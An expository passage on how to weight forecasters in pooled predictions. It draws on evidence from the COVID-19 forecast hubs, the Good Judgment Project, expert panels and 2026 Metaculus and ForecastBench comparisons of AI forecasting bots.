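When the lead passes back and forth among a few forecasters, sharing weight with everyone is wasteful. Identifying the new leader adds up to ln N to the pool's loss at each switch, or 5.6 nats for 274 bots. Bousquet and Warmuth proposed in 2002 to mix in old weights instead, so that the shared weight goes mostly to past leaders. Mourtada and Maillard describe a related method in which each forecaster has an active and a dormant weight. The active weight is updated on the forecaster's own accuracy, while the dormant weight is updated as if the forecaster had made the pool's forecast. After each question, a small part of each moves to the other. A former leader therefore has a large dormant weight that helps it regain influence when it becomes accurate again. The method also adds some loss, because the pool's weights must adjust both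 when a forecaster stops being useful and when it starts again. By the paper's bounds, it beats a falling share on each switch only if the forecasters in the pool outnumber the questions asked so far.

A forecaster loses all its weight if it gives a probability of 0 to an event that then happens. Fixed share and minimum weights both give it some weight back, but they discard its earlier record. Koolen and de Rooij describe an alternative, due to Vovk, for forecasters who are good but occasionally make a wild prediction. The operator mixes a little of a safe forecast into every answer. With 2% of the weight on a forecast of 0.5, a forecast of 0 becomes 0.01 and loses at most 4.6 nats, while a forecast of 0.8 becomes 0.794. For bots that sometimes return 0 or 1 because of a bug, this is probably better than restoring their weight afterwards.

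Every rule that pays a subsidy per head also rewards duplicates, since the owner of ten copies of a bot collects ten shares.

### Letting new forecasters in

A new AI model has no record, so the operator has to choose its first weight. The simplest choice is to treat the newcomer as a forecaster that skipped every earlier question. Mourtada and Maillard show that under log loss this gives the 101st forecaster a weight of 1/101 and shrinks all the other weights by the same proportion. From then on, the pool's total loss exceeds the newcomer's by at most ln M, where M is the number of forecasters that have joined by the end. Their method also works with a falling share, so one rule handles both new forecasters and poor performers that improve.

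Under log loss, letting a newcomer enter with a share e of the weight can raise the pool's total loss by at most −ln(1 − e) compared with leaving the newcomer out. A larger share lets a newcomer that forecasts well reach a high weight sooner. The table assumes a newcomer that beats the rest of the pool by 0.05 nats per question.

| Entry weight | Most it can cost the pool, in total | Questions until the newcomer has half the weight |
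|---|---|---|
| 1/101 | 0.01 nats | about 92 |
| 10% | 0.11 nats | about 44 |
| 20% | 0.22 nats | about 28 |

Giving a useless new forecaster 10% of the weight loses a tenth of a nat once, while being slow to trust a much better one loses almost 0.05 nats on every question until its weight rises. Since new AI models are often better than the ones they replace, a generous starting weight seems sensible. But the losses add up, and admitting twelve useless newcomers at 10% each could lose 1.3 nats.

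*Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles* (Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues, 2011) applies fixed share to a pool that grows on a schedule. Each new model learns only from recent data, while the oldest uses the whole history, so the pool contains some forecasters suited to stable conditions and others suited to a sudden break. Shalizi and colleagues tested this on 252 quarters of US GDP growth, adding a model every four years and allowing for 15 changes of leader, which made *a* about 0.06. A new model entered with a weight of *a* divided by the number of models. With 16 models that was less than 0.4%, compared with about 6% for an equal share. Shalizi and colleagues call the entry weight an important issue, and this comparison suggests that theirs was too low.

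Another way to keep weak forecasters involved is to separate their pay from their weight in the pool, as Vitali and Pinson (2025) do for a wind-power forecasting market in *Probabilistic Prediction Markets with Intermittent Contributions*. A client pays a fixed sum for each session. Each participating forecaster receives an equal share, adjusted up or down for its accuracy relative to the others, and nobody can lose money. A separate learning rule changes the weights by fixed-size steps instead of multiplying them, so even a weight of zero can rise again.

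Vitali and Pinson tested the market on Belgian offshore wind power in 2025 with nine forecasting models. One, a neural network using German weather forecasts, started with a small weight but had the largest weight for the median forecast by July and August. Its pay barely reflected this, and it ranked eighth of nine in total reward. Pay for the best and worst forecasters differed by only 1–3% in any month. That keeps weak forecasters solvent but gives them little reason to improve.

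Vitali and Pinson's market allows members to miss sessions, but its membership is fixed, and they leave changing membership to future work. Its pay rule would not suit newcomers as it stands, because part of the pay depends on a long-term score that starts at zero and, in the wind test, had an effective memory of 90 daily sessions. An accurate newcomer joining established forecasters would receive almost nothing from that part at first, and only about 63% of an equal share after 90 days.

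### Evidence from the COVID-19 forecast hubs

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a large test of track-record weights under changing conditions. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts of deaths, and later of cases, from many research teams and pooled them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The teams forecast one to four weeks ahead and attached probabilities to a range of possible values. The hub scored the forecasts with the *weighted interval score*, which is lower for forecasts that are narrow and close to the actual number.

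*Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022) tested an equal-weight median of all the forecasts against "trained" pools. The trained pools included only the ten teams with the best scores over the previous 12 weeks and weighted each in proportion to e^(−θ × score). This is the multiplicative-weights formula with learning rate θ, except that the score covers a moving window instead of the whole record. Each week the researchers chose the θ that would have worked best over that window.

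Until the end of April 2021, while Ray and colleagues were developing the methods, the trained pools did better than the equal-weight ones for both cases and deaths. The researchers then stopped changing the methods and tested them on new forecasts from May 2021 to March 2022. The trained pools were still better for deaths but worse for cases.

For deaths, a few teams forecast well throughout, and the trained median beat the equal-weight median in nearly every week. Ray and colleagues think this is because deaths follow cases, so a good model can use cases to predict a change of direction. Cases have no comparable early signal, and the best recent case forecasters were often just extrapolating the current trend.

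The leading case forecaster also kept changing. One strong team stopped contributing in June 2021, and the trained pool shifted weight to a model called Karlen-pypm. In July that model was the only one to predict rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It then predicted continued growth as the wave receded, and within a few weeks it had the worst score. Another model followed the same pattern in January 2022, predicting the rise of the Omicron wave and then overshooting near the peak. In each wave, the trained pool raised the model's weight just as its performance collapsed.

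Giving more weight back to poor performers would not obviously have helped. A moving 12-week window already forgets old failures, as discounting does, but it rewarded recent successes too late. A four-week-ahead forecast takes four weeks to score, and a wave can turn in that time. Ray and colleagues also calculated the best weights for each week in hindsight, and found that they were only weakly related from one week to the next. Giving weight back to a neglected forecaster helps only if its good spell lasts longer than the pool takes to respond to it. Early and Late each led for 200 questions in a row, which is a much easier case.

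Limiting the largest weight did help. Ray and colleagues reran the trained pools with maximum weights between 0.1 and 1. For cases, limits of about 0.2 or 0.3 produced large improvements, mostly near the peaks of waves. For deaths, any limit of about 0.3 or higher made little difference, because the trained pool rarely gave one model a large weight. A limit of 0.1, which gives the ten selected teams equal weight, was unhelpful for both. The hub adopted a limit of 0.3 in January 2022. The researchers chose that value using past data, so the improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated.

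The methods didn't transfer to Europe, where the trained pools did worse than the equal-weight median for both cases and deaths. About half of the European teams covered only a few countries, so a pool of the ten best teams often had only a few forecasts for a given country. Operators of AI pools could easily face the same problem, because bots often skip questions.

Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues (2023), in *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, studied 48 models in 32 countries over 52 weeks. They found that using the median instead of the mean to combine forecasts mattered more than the choice of weights. Their equal-weight pool did better than 83% of the models' case forecasts and 91% of their death forecasts.

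Some evidence from the US instead favors weighting by past performance. In *A Quantitative Evaluation of COVID-19 Epidemiological Models*, a pool weighted by past scores lost less accuracy in its four-week-ahead forecasts than an unweighted pool when the epidemic changed course in December 2020. The difference was smaller for weekly cases than for cumulative deaths, which fits what Ray and colleagues found.

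The hubs pooled forecasts from research teams, most of which used epidemiological or statistical models, so the argument for re-endowment in pools of LLMs rests on theory. In theory, redistributing a small share of the weight, around 1%, seems to protect a small pool at little loss in accuracy. But the theory doesn't show how often the lead among AI forecasters changes or how long a new leader stays ahead.

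## Did weighting by track record help with human forecasters?

Weighting by track record mostly helped with human forecasters. The best evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that entered a US government forecasting tournament in 2011 and won it. Writers often cite its results as support for picking the people with the best records, weighting those people unequally, and using a betting market to do the weighting. The data strongly support the first. Unequal weights helped in a large mixed crowd but seem to have added little within a group of good forecasters. Markets beat the plain average but did no better than an explicit formula.

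### The tournament and its algorithm

IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence services, sponsored the tournament. Five university teams competed over four seasons of about nine months, on questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a given date. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,246 people started the project's first year. They could update their forecasts whenever they liked. The project scored each person's latest forecast on every day a question was open, then averaged the daily scores. It used the doubled version of the Brier score, so the project's scores below are half the published ones.

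After the first year, the project put the top 2% of its forecasters, 60 people, in five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that for two years in a row they did not slip back toward the average, as would be expected if luck had produced their records. But they had also gained a title and able teammates, so their later scores reflect the effects of this treatment as well as of selecting good forecasters.

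The project dropped older forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and extremized the pooled result. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) describes one version, which kept only the newest 20% of forecasts on each question. It rated each forecaster from 0.1 for the worst past Brier score to 1 for the best, then raised that rating to the fourth power to get the forecaster's weight. The best forecaster therefore counted 10,000 times as much as the worst, and about 11 times as much as someone halfway up the scale. These weights are far from the cautious shrinkage toward equal weights that the economic forecasting literature recommends. The researchers took all of these settings from an earlier year's data.

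### What each step added

Dana and colleagues studied 535 people randomly assigned to a prediction market in the project's third year. Before placing an order, each trader had to state a probability for the event. This produced two forecasts on each of 113 yes/no questions, the market price and a pool of the stated probabilities, from the same people with the same information.

| Forecast | Brier score | Change from the previous step |
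|---|---|---|
| Plain average of stated beliefs | 0.142 | |
| Newest 20% only | 0.125 | −12% |
| Plus weights for past accuracy and frequent updating | 0.109 | −13% |
| Plus extremizing | 0.105 | −3% |
| Market price, for comparison | 0.114 | |

Dropping old forecasts helped about as much as weighting forecasters. The weights also favored forecasters who updated often, so the 13% gain did not come only from past accuracy.

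The steps ranked differently in the first-year results. Ungar, Mellors and colleagues (2012), in *The Good Judgment Project*, found that extremizing helped most and weighting people helped least. Their weights came mainly from tests of intelligence, personality and political knowledge, which may be a poorer guide than a record of actual forecasts. The order of the steps probably matters too. Ungar and colleagues explain that people who know little give answers near 0.5, which pulls the average toward 0.5. Extremizing corrects some of that, but so does giving those people little or no weight, so extremizing has less left to correct if weighting comes first.

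Other reported margins are much larger. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) reports that the algorithm beat the simple mean of a control group by as much as 60%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes margins of 60% for the first year and 78% for the second. But the control group contained different people, and Ungar and colleagues describe one outside control pool as less good, or less involved, than the project's own forecasters. These margins reflect recruitment, training and teamwork as well as the pooling method, so they can't show how much the weights contributed.

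### Picking people and weighting them

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, come closest to separating selection from weighting. They used the project's fourth season, with 136 resolved questions and four groups of forecasters:

- 139 superforecasters in ten teams, who stated probabilities (a "prediction poll")
- 122 superforecasters trading in a market
- 430 ordinary forecasters in team polls
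- 404 ordinary forecasters trading in a market

Both markets used Hanson's automated market maker.

| Brier score | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Team polls, simple average | 0.114 | 0.083 |
| Team polls, full algorithm | 0.102 | 0.078 |
| Market price | 0.108 | 0.087 |

Replacing the ordinary forecasters with superforecasters cut the simple average's error by 27%. Applying the full algorithm (recency, weights and extremizing together) to the superforecasters cut it by another 6%. The best superforecaster counted about 13 times as much as the median one, so the weights' small effect isn't because they were nearly equal. Among ordinary forecasters, whose skill presumably varied more, the same algorithm cut the error by 11%. A simple average of superforecasters still had a lower error than the full algorithm had with ordinary forecasters, 0.083 against 0.102.

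The break-even formula for estimated weights would predict this pattern. In the project's second year, forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life had a mean Brier score of 0.095 for superforecasters and 0.195 for untrained people working alone. With a gap that wide, unequal weights start to beat equal weights after about seven questions at most, for any positive correlation between the two people's errors. Pavel Atanasov, in Scientific American's *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, puts the useful length of a record at about twenty questions. Once the weak forecasters are gone, the remaining gaps are narrower and take far more questions to exploit.

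The superforecasters' advantage came entirely from distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. The two crowds were about equally well calibrated in the polls, so recalibrating the ordinary crowd's forecasts could not have closed the gap.

A small group of superforecasters was nearly as accurate as all of them. When Atanasov and colleagues averaged only two of the ten teams (24 to 28 people), the mean Brier score was 0.088, compared with 0.083 for all ten. They couldn't test a looser cutoff, such as the top 5%, because only the top 2% had worked under the same conditions. They also couldn't remove the effect of those conditions. In the third season, when all superforecasters worked in the same kind of team, those returning from the previous year beat the newly promoted ones by about 0.0125. Practice alongside other good forecasters could explain the gap, and so could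 a longer record that had weeded out some people who were just lucky.

### Better judgment or fresher forecasts?

Superforecasters also updated far more often, making 7.8 forecasts per question in the second year, compared with 1.6 for members of regular teams. The average question stayed open for 102 days, so if updates were evenly spaced, a superforecaster's latest forecast would be about a week old on a typical day and a regular team member's about a month old. Under daily scoring, having more recent forecasts would by itself put the superforecasters ahead.

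Mellers and colleagues' results from 2014 allow a comparison without this problem, because they scored forecasts according to when people made them.

| Second-year forecasts made in the question's | Superforecasters | Regular teams with training |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.125 | 0.200 |
| Middle two weeks | 0.095 | 0.140 |
| Last week | 0.035 | 0.080 |

The superforecasters led in every period, including the first week, before forecasts had time to go stale. In the fourth season, the algorithm for ordinary teams used only the newest 20% of forecasts and was still less accurate than a simple average of superforecasters. Dropping old forecasts, weighting and extremizing together closed about 40% of the gap between the simple averages of ordinary teams and superforecasters, so staleness probably explains less than half of that gap.

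It's debatable whether to subtract the effect of updating at all. The 2019 chapter by Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues calls update frequency the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. Someone who keeps checking the news is a better source of forecasts, though an operator might get the same benefit by paying everyone to check more often.

On Metaculus, where selection is less demanding, small groups of top forecasters have done worse than the crowd. One test covered 1,033 yes/no questions with at least 50 forecasters each. It compared the platform's usual forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent answers, with the same median taken over only the 5 to 30 people with the best reputation scores. The small groups never clearly beat the whole crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. The top five also did worse than the rest of the crowd.

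The crowd may have benefited from more recent forecasts, since someone among several hundred people has usually just updated, while a group of ten can go a month without an update. The reputation score was also a rough measure of accuracy, because it depended on points that people earned by participating. And nobody had told the top forecasters that they were a team or asked them to answer every question, while the project's superforecasters answered more than 70% of the questions. Picking top forecasters from a leaderboard evidently helps less than building a team from them. Metaculus's own weighted formula, which gives better forecasters more say without discarding anyone and then extremizes the result, beat both the small groups and the plain crowd in most comparisons.

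### Did markets do the weighting well?

For *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than 2,400 people to the project's markets or to polls, and followed 261 events over two seasons. Everyone in the markets started with $10,000 of play money, so wealth reflected trading and not deposits. The analysis left out the superforecasters (Penn Today, *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*).

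In both seasons, the market price was more accurate than the simple mean of the polls. When the researchers weighted the team polls by recency and past accuracy and recalibrated the result, the polls beat the market, by the largest margin early in long questions. Atanasov's article puts the reduction in error at 10–20%. The formula explicitly used the same kind of information as the market.

The 2024 study found no significant difference between markets and polls, but its markets used an automated market maker, while the earlier study's used order books. The project compared the two designs in its third season, with about 1,300 traders and 147 questions. The market maker was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.106 against 0.123 for the order book. The order book did worst on questions with few traders and soon after a question opened.

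Although the polls and the market were statistically tied in the fourth season, the polls had the lower error in both crowds, by 6% among ordinary forecasters and 10% among superforecasters. Some of that lead may come from the set-up. Most of the returning superforecasters had chosen polls over the market, which may have helped the polls a little, though Atanasov and colleagues calculate that relative scores would have had to swing by about 25% to give the market a significant advantage. The poll forecasts were also extremized, while the market prices weren't. Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices by the factor used for their polls would have improved the market's score from 0.087 to 0.081, close to the polls' 0.078.

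Market earnings identified skill less reliably than poll scores did. Among ordinary forecasters who took part in consecutive seasons, rank by market earnings in one season had a correlation of only 0.20 with rank in the next, compared with 0.38 for rank by Brier score in polls. A single large bet can greatly raise or lower a trader's earnings for the season, while a single forecast has a bounded effect on an average Brier score. At the very top, though, people who became superforecasters through their market earnings were as accurate in the superforecaster polls as those promoted from other polls. An operator can thus use a market to find a few excellent forecasters, but its ranking of everyone else, which sets the weights, is noisy.

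Bet sizes add more noise. Atanasov reports that traders often misjudged when to bet a lot or a little. In Dana and colleagues' market, the ten most active of the 535 traders ordered 44% of the shares. Averaging the price with the same traders' pooled beliefs beat the price alone on 85% of the questions, so the traders had information that their trades had not put into the price. The theory that a market price is a wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs assumes that they bet by the Kelly rule, which these traders evidently did not.

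All of these markets used play money. Good Judgment's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares superforecasters with Polymarket, a real-money market, on interest-rate decisions by four central banks. The superforecasters' average daily Brier score was 0.135, against 0.159 for Polymarket, and they were ahead on 76% of days. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, sells the superforecasters' forecasts. The 1,756 daily forecasts also cover far fewer meetings, and the superforecasters could look up Polymarket's prices.

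Penn Today reports that superforecasters' combined forecasts beat the US intelligence community's by about 30%. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* calls this a misconception. The Good Judgment Project's best pooling algorithm did outperform the analysts, but the analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market, so part of the margin reflects how each side combined its forecasts.

### Averaging a select crowd

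*The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), by Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick, proposed ranking people by whatever evidence of ability is available and averaging the top five equally. This falls between equal weights and the project's steep ones, and it is simpler than the latter because it needs only a rough ranking, which a short record can supply, rather than exact weights. Across 90 data sets, the top five's average did slightly better than the whole crowd's. The paper measured this by mean absolute error, which is not a proper score for probabilities.

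Five selected people can beat a crowd of fifty more easily when forecasters tend to make the same mistakes. If any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five has 0.60 times the squared error of one person, and the average of fifty has 0.51 times, according to the formula for the error of an average. The selected five then match the fifty if their individual squared errors are 15% lower than everyone else's. If the correlation is 0.2, the multiples are 0.36 and 0.22, and the five need squared errors 40% lower.

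### Weighting by contribution

A forecaster can have a good record and still add nothing to the pool. To address this, *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (Budescu and Chen, 2015) measures how much worse the pool's average forecast would have scored on each past question without that person. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) calls this a contribution score. Budescu and Chen weight people in proportion to their average contribution if it is positive and give everyone else zero weight.

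For forecasters A, B and C from the earlier example, the pool's Brier score was 0.188 on both questions. Without A, it would have been 0.303 on question 1 and 0.090 on question 2. A therefore improved the score by 0.115 on the first question and worsened it by 0.098 on the second, for an average contribution of 0.008. C's average contribution is also 0.008, and B's is 0.015. The resulting weights are 0.27 each for A and C and 0.46 for B.

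If an exact copy of B joins the pool, B's contribution falls by half, to 0.007, and the copy contributes the same amount. Weights based on accuracy alone would count B twice at full strength. But A's and C's contributions also fall, to just below zero, so the rule would drop both and leave only B and its copy. With only two questions, the scores are mostly noise, and a hard cutoff at zero makes that noise matter more.

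Budescu and Chen tested the method on 1,233 people forecasting almost 200 current events. It beat both the unweighted average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. They replicated the result on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, and attributed the method's success to identifying people who consistently outperform the crowd. The result is therefore mainly further evidence for selecting forecasters, since much of what the method does is give some of them zero weight.

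### Cooke's weights for expert panels

Engineers and risk analysts often need estimates of quantities that nobody will measure for decades, such as the failure rate of a dam, so the experts have no track record on them. Roger Cooke's "classical model", set out in 1991, creates a track record by adding calibration questions, often about ten, whose answers the analyst can check. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every question.

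An expert's calibration score is the p-value of a statistical test. If the expert's percentiles are right, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest one, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. With ten questions, an expert with five answers in each middle range scores 0.55, while one with three below the lowest percentile, three in each middle range and one above the highest scores 0.064. A second score rewards narrow ranges. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff. The analyst usually picks the cutoff that gives the pool its best score on the calibration questions.

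Cooke's method uses the same questions to set the weights and to judge them, which Robert Clemen objected to in a 2008 comment. He removed one calibration question at a time, recomputed the weights from the rest, and tested the combined forecast on the question he had left out. Across 14 studies, Cooke's weights had no significant advantage over equal weights.

Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the test then scores the pool on that question. Later work held out larger groups of questions. Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014) tried every size of split on nearly all the studies Cooke and his colleagues had collected, and found that performance weights did significantly better than equal ones.

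Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 newer studies. Performance weights scored higher in 32 of them when the same questions were used to set and test the weights, and in 26 when 80% of the questions set the weights and the rest tested them. The score multiplies calibration by informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted pools were about twice as informative as the equal-weight pools but had only about 75% of their calibration score. An analyst who worries more about overconfident ranges than vague ones could therefore reasonably choose equal weights.

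## Does weighting by track record help with AI forecasters?

Track records clearly help in deciding which AI forecasters to leave out of a pool. It is less clear that they help in setting unequal weights for the rest, because the largest test of learned weights also let those weights correct the models' biases.

The first LLM crowds ignored track records. In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues took the median answer of twelve LLMs to 31 questions and found it about as accurate as a crowd of some 900 people. Learning weights from so few questions would have worked badly, because with twelve forecasters, estimation noise alone would add at least 11/31, or 35%, to the pool's squared error. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the first ForecastBench ensembles, which also gave equal weight to every forecast, combining nine per question from three LLMs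 and three prompts.

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters had roughly caught up with the best humans. In July the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, and in Metaculus's summer tournament the ten best bots finished within a fraction of a point of a team of professionals. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, a company that enters bots in these contests, notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. On August 20 bots also held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result, arguing that sports databases and climate records can settle many of the benchmark's market questions and that nobody has checked how far the leading systems merely repeat market prices.

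### Picking a team by its record

Metaculus's bot tournaments are the cleanest test of selecting forecasters by track record, because they pick the team on one set of questions and test it on another. Wilson (2026), in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*, analysed the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of them. Metaculus ranked the bots by their total score on the other 198 and made the top ten the official bot team. It then pooled the team's forecasts on the 99 shared questions, counting every member equally and using the median for yes/no questions.

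The *head-to-head score* compares the bot team with the professionals. On each question it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are the ones given to the actual outcome. If the bots say 0.6, the professionals say 0.8 and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.75) = −28.8. If it doesn't happen, they score 100 × ln(0.4/0.2) = +69.3. The score is 100 times the difference in log loss, so an average of −1 means that the bots lost 0.01 nats more per question than the professionals did.

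| Team | Average head-to-head score | Bots' probability for the outcome, as a multiple of the professionals' |
|---|---|---|
| Top bot alone, spring 2026 | −4.51 | 0.956 |
| Top ten bots, spring 2026 | −1.25 | 0.988 |
| Top ten bots, summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.997 |
| All 274 bots, summer 2026 | −12.08 | 0.886 |

(The multiples are geometric averages. On questions with a numeric answer, the score compares probability densities.)

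In spring, teams of two to ten bots all scored around −2, and a team of four scored best. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten and levelled off at around 50 bots, clearly below the small teams' scores. In summer, according to Wilson, teams of 30 or more again did worse than the top ten.

### Why more bots made the team worse

The formula for the error of an average explains most of this pattern. Suppose all the bots were equally good and any two had an error correlation of 0.77, the figure Spiro measured for three LLMs. The squared error of their average would then be 0.89 times that of a single bot for two bots, 0.83 times for four, 0.79 times for ten and 0.77 times for 274. Going from ten bots to 274 could therefore cut the squared error by only about 3%, so the larger team does worse if its typical member's squared error is more than about 3% above that of the top ten. These numbers are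 only a guide because Metaculus uses medians for yes/no questions, but a median of mostly weak forecasts is also weak.

The full crowd also includes many similar bots. In spring, Metaculus itself ran more than a third of the bots to compare LLMs. These all used the same basic prompt, and eleven ran the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search tools. Equal weighting therefore gives more than a third of the total weight to bots that share a prompt, regardless of their accuracy.

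The top bots are also similar to one another. Among the makers of non-Metaculus bots who answered a survey, the ten with the best results all used GPT-5.2 or a later GPT-5 model somewhere in their final forecast. Many bots also combine several forecasts themselves, as did 86% of the winners who answered the survey in the autumn 2025 tournament. Each bot may therefore already have much of the benefit of averaging before Metaculus takes the median of the team's forecasts, which would help explain why a team of two did about as well as a team of ten.

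### How much of the ranking is luck?

The differences between the best teams are small compared with the noise. The official spring team's 95% interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, which implies that the score typically varies by about 18 points from one question to the next. With that much noise, it would take about 800 questions, not 99, to distinguish a true gap of 1.25 points from zero. The summer figure of −0.26 has a p-value of 0.935, which implies an interval of roughly −6.5 to 6. This is wider than the spring interval, so the improvement between the two seasons could easily be chance. The improvement since the second quarter of 2025, when the bot team scored −20.03, is much too large to be chance. The summer gap of 11.8 points between the top ten bots and all 274 is very probably too large as well.

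The comparison with human professionals also has some quirks. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots answered in the last hour and a half of that time and so had slightly fresher news. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots won, it was often by a larger margin.

Selection worked even though the ranking was rough. Six of the ten bots that Metaculus picked in spring were also among the ten best on the 99 shared questions. Ten bots picked at random from the 173 would on average have included fewer than one of those ten. Near the cutoff, the order depended on which questions counted. A bot called laertes made the top ten on the 198 qualifying questions and one called cassi did not, but the reverse was true on all 297 questions. Both were still in the top four of the Metaculus Cup by August.

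Within the top ten, the spring results give no basis for unequal weights. The bots' average scores on the full set of questions ranged from 13.2 to 18.9, with confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, and Metaculus could not clearly distinguish any of them from the others. By the rule of thumb from the economic literature, if the best weights would improve a ten-member pool by 2%, estimated weights would need about 450 questions to match equal ones. That is more than twice the number of questions used to pick the team. Many of the bots will also have changed by the next tournament.

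Ranking by total score is also a mild form of shrinkage. Dividing a bot's total by the number of questions in the tournament gives its average score times the share of questions it answered, so skipping most of the questions pulls a bot toward zero, the score of an average participant. The bot futuresearch had an average good enough for the top five, but it answered only 51 questions and finished 41st. Its low rank may have been unfair to a good forecaster, but 51 questions are too few to tell.

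How a bot is built gives an operator some evidence of its accuracy before any of its questions resolve. Metaculus ran eight LLMs at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and the higher setting did better in all eight comparisons. If the two settings were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of that would be 0.4%, though the comparisons were not fully independent because all the bots answered the same questions. But the newest model isn't always the best choice. GPT-5.1 at high effort came first among Metaculus's own bots, ahead of GPT-5.2 at high effort, and the older o3 came fourth.

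### Learned weights on ForecastBench

The Metaculus teams test selection but not unequal weights. Peng and colleagues test weights on a much larger scale, using forecasts that ForecastBench collected from July 2024 to June 2026. They formed 16 overlapping groups from 70 LLM forecasters, so that all the members of a group had answered at least 1,000 of the same questions. (Some of these questions are parts of larger ones, such as whether it will rain in one city but not in another.) In each group, they identified the model with the best Brier score and asked whether the combined forecasts of two weaker models could match it. There were 1,121 such pairs.

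For each pair they split the shared questions at random into two halves. On one half they found the two coefficients, neither of them negative, that gave the lowest Brier score for the forecast

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂

with a ceiling of 1. They then kept the coefficients fixed and scored the forecast on the other half. They did the same with log-odds in place of probabilities.

The learned linear rule had a lower Brier score than the simple mean for 85% of the pairs. It beat both members of the pair 96% of the time, compared with 66% for the simple mean, and matched or beat the strongest model in 28.1% of pairs, compared with 6.2%.

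| Rule | Pairs that match or beat the strongest model's Brier score | Pairs that match or beat its calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of probabilities | 6.2% | 24.2% |
| Learned linear pool | 28.1% | 68.9% |
| Simple mean of log-odds | 4.6% | 27.9% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7.5% | 26.0% |

Peng and colleagues measured calibration error by sorting forecasts into ten bands and comparing the average forecast in each band with how often the events happened. The learned linear pool has its largest advantage on this measure, which suggests that much of its success comes from recalibration.

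### Weights that also recalibrate

Peng and colleagues did not require the weights to add up to 1, so the pooled forecast could fall outside the range of its members' forecasts. In a group of models from 2023 and 2024, the best pair was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with coefficients of 0.532 and 0.133. These add up to 0.665, so the pooled forecast is only 0.665 even if both models are certain that an event will happen. If both models forecast 0.6, the pooled forecast is 0.40, and if both forecast 0.2, it is 0.13.

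That mostly corrects for models that give events too high a probability, and it would have helped even if the two models had been identical. The log-odds rule cannot lower every forecast at once. When its coefficients add up to less than 1, it moves forecasts toward 0.5, so with the same total of 0.665 it would lower 0.6 to 0.57 but raise 0.2 to 0.28. Both rules can favour the better model in a pair, so this difference may be the main reason the learned linear rule matched the strongest model nearly four times as often as the learned log-odds rule did.

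The coefficients fit this explanation. Peng and colleagues single out five groups where pairs gained most, and in each group the best linear pair's coefficients add up to between 0.66 and 0.79. In seven other groups, made up mostly of newer models, they add up to between 0.99 and 1.06, so there is almost no correction and the coefficients behave like ordinary weights. Some of these weights are very unequal, such as 0.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.13 for GPT-5 Nano.

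Peng and colleagues checked whether recalibration alone could explain the results. They applied *Platt scaling*, a two-parameter correction to a model's log-odds, to each weaker model separately. The best corrected model matched the strongest model in 7 of the 16 groups, while the best learned linear pair did so in 11. The best corrected model matched that pair in only 2 groups. Combining two models therefore seems to add something beyond recalibration.

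This control leaves several questions open, though. The best pair comes from 1,121 candidates and the best single model from only 190, so there were more chances for a pair to score well by luck. The comparison also used the strongest model without any correction, although an operator who can recalibrate a pair of weak models can recalibrate a strong one too. And the control does not separate the effect of unequal weights from the effect of averaging. That would take a pair with equal weights and the same freedom to rescale the result, or learned weights that must add up to 1. Without either comparison, the difference between 28.1% and 6.2% is an upper limit on what unequal weights achieved, and probably a loose one.

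### Random splits and choices made in hindsight

An operator learns weights from past questions and applies them to future ones. Peng and colleagues instead split each group's questions at random, so the training and test halves cover the same months, and parts of the same question could fall in both. If a model overstated the chance of "yes" in one period, coefficients fitted to the training half could correct for this in the test half. Weights that rely on such patterns may work less well on next month's questions. A split by date would have been a harder and more useful test.

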